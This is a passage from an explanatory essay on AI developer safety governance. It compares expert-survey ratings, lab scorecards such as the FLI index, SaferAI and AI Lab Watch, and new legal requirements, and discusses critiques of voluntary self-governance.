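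The list also asks developers to pay outsiders who find flaws, report incidents, publish safety plans and share safety research. Brundage and colleagues point out that an AI flaw may have no ready fix, so a bounty scheme needs rules on rewards and on when to disclose a problem. They also suggest that a neutral body collect incident reports and remove the names, because reporting an incident embarrasses the company but mainly helps others. There has been some progress on bounties and incident reports. Meta's bounties now cover catastrophic risks, and OpenAI regularly publishes accounts of malicious uses it has disrupted. Safety plans are weaker. The institute's reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" for extreme risks even at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and rated those three above the rest only because they had done more research and given more support to outside researchers.

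### How far developers have gone

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent out a survey, which five companies answered. Seven independent experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew about, choosing how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+.

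In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They assessed only what companies had promised in writing. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

| Company | Index: overall grade | Index: governance | Index: risk assessment | Framework score |
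|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | C+ | 34% |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- | C+ | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ | 21% |
| Z.ai | D- | F | F | no framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | no framework |
| xAI | F | F | D- | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | no framework |
| Mistral | F | F | F | no framework |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published whistleblowing policies, and a policy doesn't guarantee that whistleblowers are treated well. The reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Schuett and colleagues would expect these weaknesses in advisory bodies without binding powers.

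Outside testing is more common than independent auditing, and almost no company has outsiders check its own safety evaluations. OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their external testers, which limits the testers' independence. Other companies disclose little about whether their testers can publish freely. OpenAI also said that its staff had used a model widely before external testing of it was finished.

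Stelling and colleagues found similar gaps. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic documented a position resembling an executive risk officer. Developers could improve their governance a great deal by copying each other. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51% overall and 75% on governance, where the median is 20%.

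Both assessments have limits. The institute has to assume that official reports are truthful, and a careful but secretive company may score badly. Some indicators are also debatable measures of safety. One rewards companies for answering the institute's survey, and another for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

Stelling and colleagues measured whether a framework describes a practice, not whether the practice is good or the company follows it. They mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a report it had committed to publish. Their benchmark is deliberately demanding and comes from earlier work that SaferAI contributed to. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, from before it dropped its commitment to pause.

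### What the law now requires

Some of the list's requests have since become legal duties. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover how they protect unreleased model weights and use outside assessors, though the law doesn't require them to hire any. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and can't retaliate against employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks.

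A violation can cost up to $1 million, but Stelling and colleagues note that it isn't clear what counts as violating a framework. In many frameworks, the company says only that it "may consider" an important step such as a pause, and it would be hard to prove that the company had broken such a promise.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic (large-scale) risks to test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the models and the hardware they run on. A developer can choose to show that it complies by signing the Code of Practice, which requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework.

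Neither law requires an ethics board or a windfall clause. Illinois has gone further than California on audits, and the Future of Life Institute points to Illinois's SB 315, which requires independent audits. How much those audits achieve will depend on who the auditors are, who pays them and how much the developers let them see.

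## Where did the items come from, and how well supported are they?

By a rough count, the list includes 55 works. About half are research papers or reports from institutes, and about a third are essays, talks and posts, many of them from forums or personal blogs. Five describe what developers do or plan to do, such as OpenAI's account of its approach to safety and what Stein-Perlman labels an "unofficial and incomplete" summary of DeepMind's. The other three are the private or unpublished pieces.

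Three people wrote or co-wrote more than a quarter of these works. Jonas Schuett of GovAI contributed to at least seven, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, wrote five, and Stein-Perlman wrote four. Two entries that recommend the same measure may therefore not represent independent opinions.

Few of the works test whether a measure makes AI safer. Most argue from general principles or from experience in other industries, as Schuett does for internal audit. The broadest support for the list's contents is therefore the survey by Schuett and colleagues, which Stein-Perlman lists first, but it can only show what experts believe.

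### The GovAI survey

Schuett and colleagues invited 92 people whom they considered leading experts, and 51 replied. They chose sectors first, then organisations within each sector, then people within each organisation, and finally added some individuals from elsewhere. Twenty-five respondents worked at AI developers, 13 in academia and 13 in civil society (think tanks and nonprofits). Respondents could name more than one sector.

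Respondents rated 50 statements about what developers should do, from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"). The statements came from developers' existing practices, their announced plans, proposals in the literature, and conversations with other experts. Respondents could skip 20 of the statements, and half of the respondents finished within 11 minutes.

Respondents agreed with nearly everything. The average rating was 1.39, and only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings expressed disagreement. Seven practices each had the support of 50 of the 51 respondents (98%). These included risk assessment before release, dangerous capability evaluations, third-party audits of models, and red teaming, in which a developer hires outsiders to attack its model and look for weaknesses.

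The table gives some of the average ratings, with the heading in Stein-Perlman's list that comes closest to each practice.

| Practice | Average rating | Closest heading in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 1.9 | Coordination; Transparency |
| Third-party audits of models | 1.8 | Transparency |
| Checking research for possible harm before publishing it | 1.7 | Publication practices |
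| Reporting safety incidents | 1.7 | Miscellanea |
| Pausing training if a model proves dangerous enough | 1.6 | Coordination |
| Internal audit team | 1.3 | Transparency |
| Staged deployment | 1.3 | none |
| Considering release only through a controlled service | 1.2 | Structured access |
| Letting other developers' researchers examine a model before release | 0.7 | Coordination |
| Notifying other developers before release | 0.4 | Coordination |

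Coordination is the first heading under "Ideas" in the list, but the lowest-rated of the 50 survey statements was that developers should notify other developers before a release. It was the only one without majority support. About 42% of respondents agreed with it, 29% were neutral and 16% said they didn't know.

The conflict is smaller than it looks. Stein-Perlman doesn't say that the headings are in order of importance, and most of the items under coordination are shared tests, safety standards and agreements not to build dangerous models. Respondents strongly supported the tests. They also wanted developers to share information about security threats (1.5), and nobody disagreed. They were much less sure about telling rivals of a coming release or letting them examine the model first.

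The survey didn't ask respondents for their reasons. Schuett and colleagues suggest that some may have thought it unrealistic to expect developers to notify each other. At a workshop they held during the survey, participants named antitrust law and the incentive to race among the obstacles to best practices in general. No survey statement covered an agreement among rivals to pause together, which is the hardest kind of coordination, so the ratings aren't evidence for or against such an agreement.

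Respondents from developers gave higher ratings on average (1.54) than those from civil society (1.36) or academia (1.16). Schuett and colleagues infer that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more. Their statistical test overstates how certain the difference in ratings is, because it pools all the ratings and treats each person's 45 or so answers as if they came from different people.

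No statement showed a significant difference between sectors. Developers' staff were keener than academics on letting rivals examine models (1.2 against 0.3), but less keen on notifying a government before release (0.5 against 1.5). They were also less keen than everyone else on pausing the training of a dangerous model (1.4 against 1.9). With so few respondents, these gaps could easily be chance. If they are real, they suggest that developers' staff are less enthusiastic than others about measures that would delay a model or involve the government.

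Stein-Perlman recommends the paper for its "100 ideas", but survey respondents rated only 50 of them. Respondents suggested the other 50 when asked what was missing. Two people proposed a merge-and-assist clause, a promise to stop competing with a rival that is close to building AGI and to help it instead. Two others wanted an internal review board. Each of the remaining ideas came from one person, though some have held up well. One respondent wanted developers to protect whistleblowers, which California now partly requires, and another wanted developers to track how well their models could automate AI research.

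### The Unjournal's objections

Two unnamed evaluators assessed the paper for The Unjournal in May 2025. Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025), who managed the process, report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that both evaluators rated it highly and thought it valuable for policy. They also disclose a minor conflict of interest in the second evaluation.

*Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) warns that the survey's sample probably contained too many people who already cared about safety. The names of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named publicly support this. At least seven of them also wrote something on Stein-Perlman's list: Karnofsky, Toby Shevlane, Robert Trager, Andrew Trask, Shahar Avin, Gillian Hadfield and Rohin Shah. The survey is a poor independent check on the list because some of the same people contributed to both.

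Schuett and colleagues concede much of this. They say that their choice of experts probably favoured people they knew, and that those who replied may differ from those who didn't. They suggest that future surveys include specialists from other dangerous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. Those specialists might well favour outside audits too, but this survey can't show whether they do.

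The second evaluator objected that some statements described what developers already did or planned to do, so developers' staff may have been approving their employers' policies. That would explain their higher ratings at least as well as their closeness to the technology does. In explaining where the statements came from, Schuett and colleagues cite risk assessment before release and dangerous capability evaluations as existing practices, and third-party model audits as a planned one. These are the three highest-rated statements in the survey.

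Both evaluators also doubted that agreement in principle meant much. A respondent could support red teaming without deciding whether it was worth delaying a product. Schuett and colleagues had already acknowledged in the 2023 paper that the abstract wording probably raised agreement. They call the high agreement "a feature, not a bug", because others can work out the details of the practices that have broad support.

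That is a reasonable defence of a first survey, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether an audit is worth falling three months behind a rival. For example, the statement about pausing the training of a dangerous model got 1.6 but didn't mention competitors, and Anthropic later cited competition when it dropped its pledge to pause.

One evaluator also questioned how the ratings could show that developers needed better risk management. The ratings alone don't show this, and Schuett and colleagues also relied on finding no public sign that the developers had a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team. Respondents rated those three measures 1.3 or 1.4, about the survey average. They rated adopting a formal company-wide risk management framework only 1.0, and a quarter said they didn't know.

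### From a reading list to a scorecard

After 2023, Stein-Perlman spent less time collecting other people's proposals and more time choosing among them and checking what companies did. The first version of his website AI Lab Watch, launched on 30 April 2024, listed actions that developers could take and scored the companies on them. His EA Forum page shows 128 points for the announcement, more than four times as many as for the reading list.

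In a long critical comment on that first version, one reader complained that it rewarded promises companies could easily break and gave no credit for having a chief risk officer or an internal audit committee. The same reader thought the security scores were backwards, because large technology companies have far more experience protecting data than start-ups do. Stein-Perlman welcomed the criticism and acknowledged elsewhere that security is hard to judge from public information. Another reader pointed out that a company could rank first and still be unacceptably dangerous.

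Stein-Perlman's *What AI companies should do* (October 2024) is much shorter than the reading list and covers actions that a responsible developer should take even if its rivals don't. Stein-Perlman argues that each is worth the loss of competitiveness. The post omits coordination, the first heading in 2023, because companies acting together could make greater sacrifices and would need different advice. It also omits ethics boards and the windfall clause.

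Security, which had a single line in 2023, now comes first. Stein-Perlman wanted developers to be able to protect their model weights from the most capable state hackers at about three months' notice, though they didn't have to run such protection yet. He thought they might need that ability by 2027. As an example of the maximum acceptable burden, the post gives $10 billion upfront, another $10 billion a year and a 75% slowdown in research. It recommends starting with physical changes to data centres, because AI will later be less help with those than with other security measures.

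Stein-Perlman also proposed that, by the time AI could triple the pace of research, developers should show outside auditors their risk assessments and release plans. The auditors would publish a summary and an overall risk estimate. Further advice covers letting staff speak openly about risk and dealing with models that might work against their developers.

The post is more decisive than the reading list but no better supported. Stein-Perlman mostly doesn't justify the actions. He says "almost none of this post is original" and credits the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt with inspiring much of it. In a footnote, he says he is unsure whether preventing misuse is worth it, and whether outside review of a developer's risk assessments achieves much if only one developer agrees to it. The post lists the GovAI survey at the end, as "an old list".

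Stein-Perlman rebuilt the scorecard from scratch in May 2025. AI Lab Watch (2025) has seven categories, each containing several criteria. Stein-Perlman weighted them by how important they were for safety at the time and how much the available evidence revealed. Risk assessment counts for 27% of the total and planning for only 6%. In July 2025 the overall scores were:

- Anthropic, 27%
- Google DeepMind, 21%
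- OpenAI, 17%
- Meta, 5%
- xAI and Microsoft, 3% each
- DeepSeek, 1%

Anthropic led mainly because of its scores in two categories, supporting safety research (68%) and risk assessment (44%). It scored only 3% for preparing the kind of security that the 2024 post put first, and no company scored more than 5% in that category.

In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote, "I don't feel great about the numbers", and described the site as mostly a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds asked why it then had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman replied that they were "much better than nothing" and conveyed real information. One of the site's designers added that the numbers helped readers find the interesting parts of what would otherwise be a huge amount of prose.

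Another reader, Anders Lindström, called it silly to score companies on guesswork and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Nobody in the thread answered. Each percentage is the share of available points a company earned under Stein-Perlman's criteria, and Anthropic had earned about a quarter. The score doesn't measure the probability that a company will avoid disaster or how much of the safety it needs is in place. The site describes the scores and weights as "largely judgment calls".

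The order of the leading companies doesn't depend much on the weights, though. If all seven categories counted equally, Anthropic would score about 26%, Google DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15%. The choice of criteria matters more. The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI used their own criteria, and both also ranked Anthropic first but put OpenAI ahead of Google DeepMind.

Stein-Perlman was also building a second site to examine what companies claimed about their dangerous capability evaluations. AI Lab Watch's *i made a new safety scorecard* calls it "approximately the only analysis" of these evaluations that Stein-Perlman knew of. But a project run by one person is easily interrupted, and by the end of 2025 Stein-Perlman was posting about political donations and tax. The EA Forum profile now reads "Researching donation opportunities. Previously: ailabwatch.org."

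### Does advising developers work?

All these lists and scores are based on the assumption that developers respond to good advice or to embarrassment. The commenter who asked for more criticism in the *Lab governance reading list* suggested including people who doubt this, such as Max Tegmark and Connor Leahy. According to the commenter, they see much of the work on developers' self-governance as "safety-washing", which makes a company look careful without making it more careful.

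Sceptics also argue that public pressure is weak compared with the money at stake. The retreat from pledges to pause fits that argument well, and so do some of Stein-Perlman's findings. His posts from May 2024 include "AI companies aren't really using external evaluators" and one that calls Google DeepMind's new safety framework "weak and unambitious".

The survey provides little evidence that the advice influenced developers. Developers test for dangerous capabilities, but they were already working on that when the experts endorsed it. Internal audit is a better test of whether advice has any influence because, as far as outsiders could tell, no leading developer had it when the experts endorsed it. Two years later, most of the companies SaferAI studied still scored zero on it.

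Safety frameworks are a more encouraging case, and outsiders probably deserve some credit for their adoption. In the spring of 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, was writing a standard for leading developers on dangerous capability evaluations. Anthropic published its first framework that September, and by 2025 a dozen companies had one.

Advice could also work through governments. Schuett and colleagues describe a simple path in which companies try out different measures, the better ones become accepted practice, standards bodies write them down, and legislators make them compulsory. Companies that had ignored the advice would then have to follow it. But companies might abandon a measure before any law requires it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the voluntary system as eroding before governments have a durable replacement.
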